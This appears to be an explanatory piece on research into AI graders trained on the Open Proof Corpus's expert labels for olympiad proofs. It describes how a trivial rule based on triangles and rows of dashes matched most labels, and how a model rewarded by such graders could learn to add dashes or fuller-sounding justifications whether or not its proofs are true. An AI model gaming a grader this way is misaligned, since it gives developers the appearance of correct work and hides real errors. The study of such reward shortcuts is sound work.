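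Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues argue that the Open Proof Corpus's labels are too noisy for training strong graders, because GPT-OSS-120B already matched the labels 87.7% of the time, close to the 90.4% they give for human accuracy. They overstate the problem, because 90.4% is how often two judges agreed with each other. A perfect grader would match about 95% of the labels.

Their evidence that AI graders can learn shortcuts from expert labels is stronger. A trivial rule matched 65% of the corpus's test labels. It failed every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle and, among the rest, passed only those containing a row of three dashes. The rule worked because models often got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's more accurate models often separated sections with dashes. An AI grader can learn such shortcuts even if every expert label is correct, and a model trained on its scores could then learn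 to add dashes.

The team also trained an AI grader on the corpus's labels and tested it on other problems. Human graders considered 54% of the contest proofs it passed correct, up from 23% before training. On difficult problems with numerical answers, the share of passed solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, although the trained grader passed far fewer solutions. The researchers suspect that it had mainly learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications. A model rewarded by such a grader would learn to justify its steps more fully, whether or not they were true.

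Expert labels are therefore probably good enough for olympiad problems that a model already solves fairly often, because correct proofs earn most of the reward. They are much riskier on research problems, where correct proofs are rare and few specialists can check the labels. Developers who train on research problems need formal proofs or slow, independent audits for at least some of the accepted answers.
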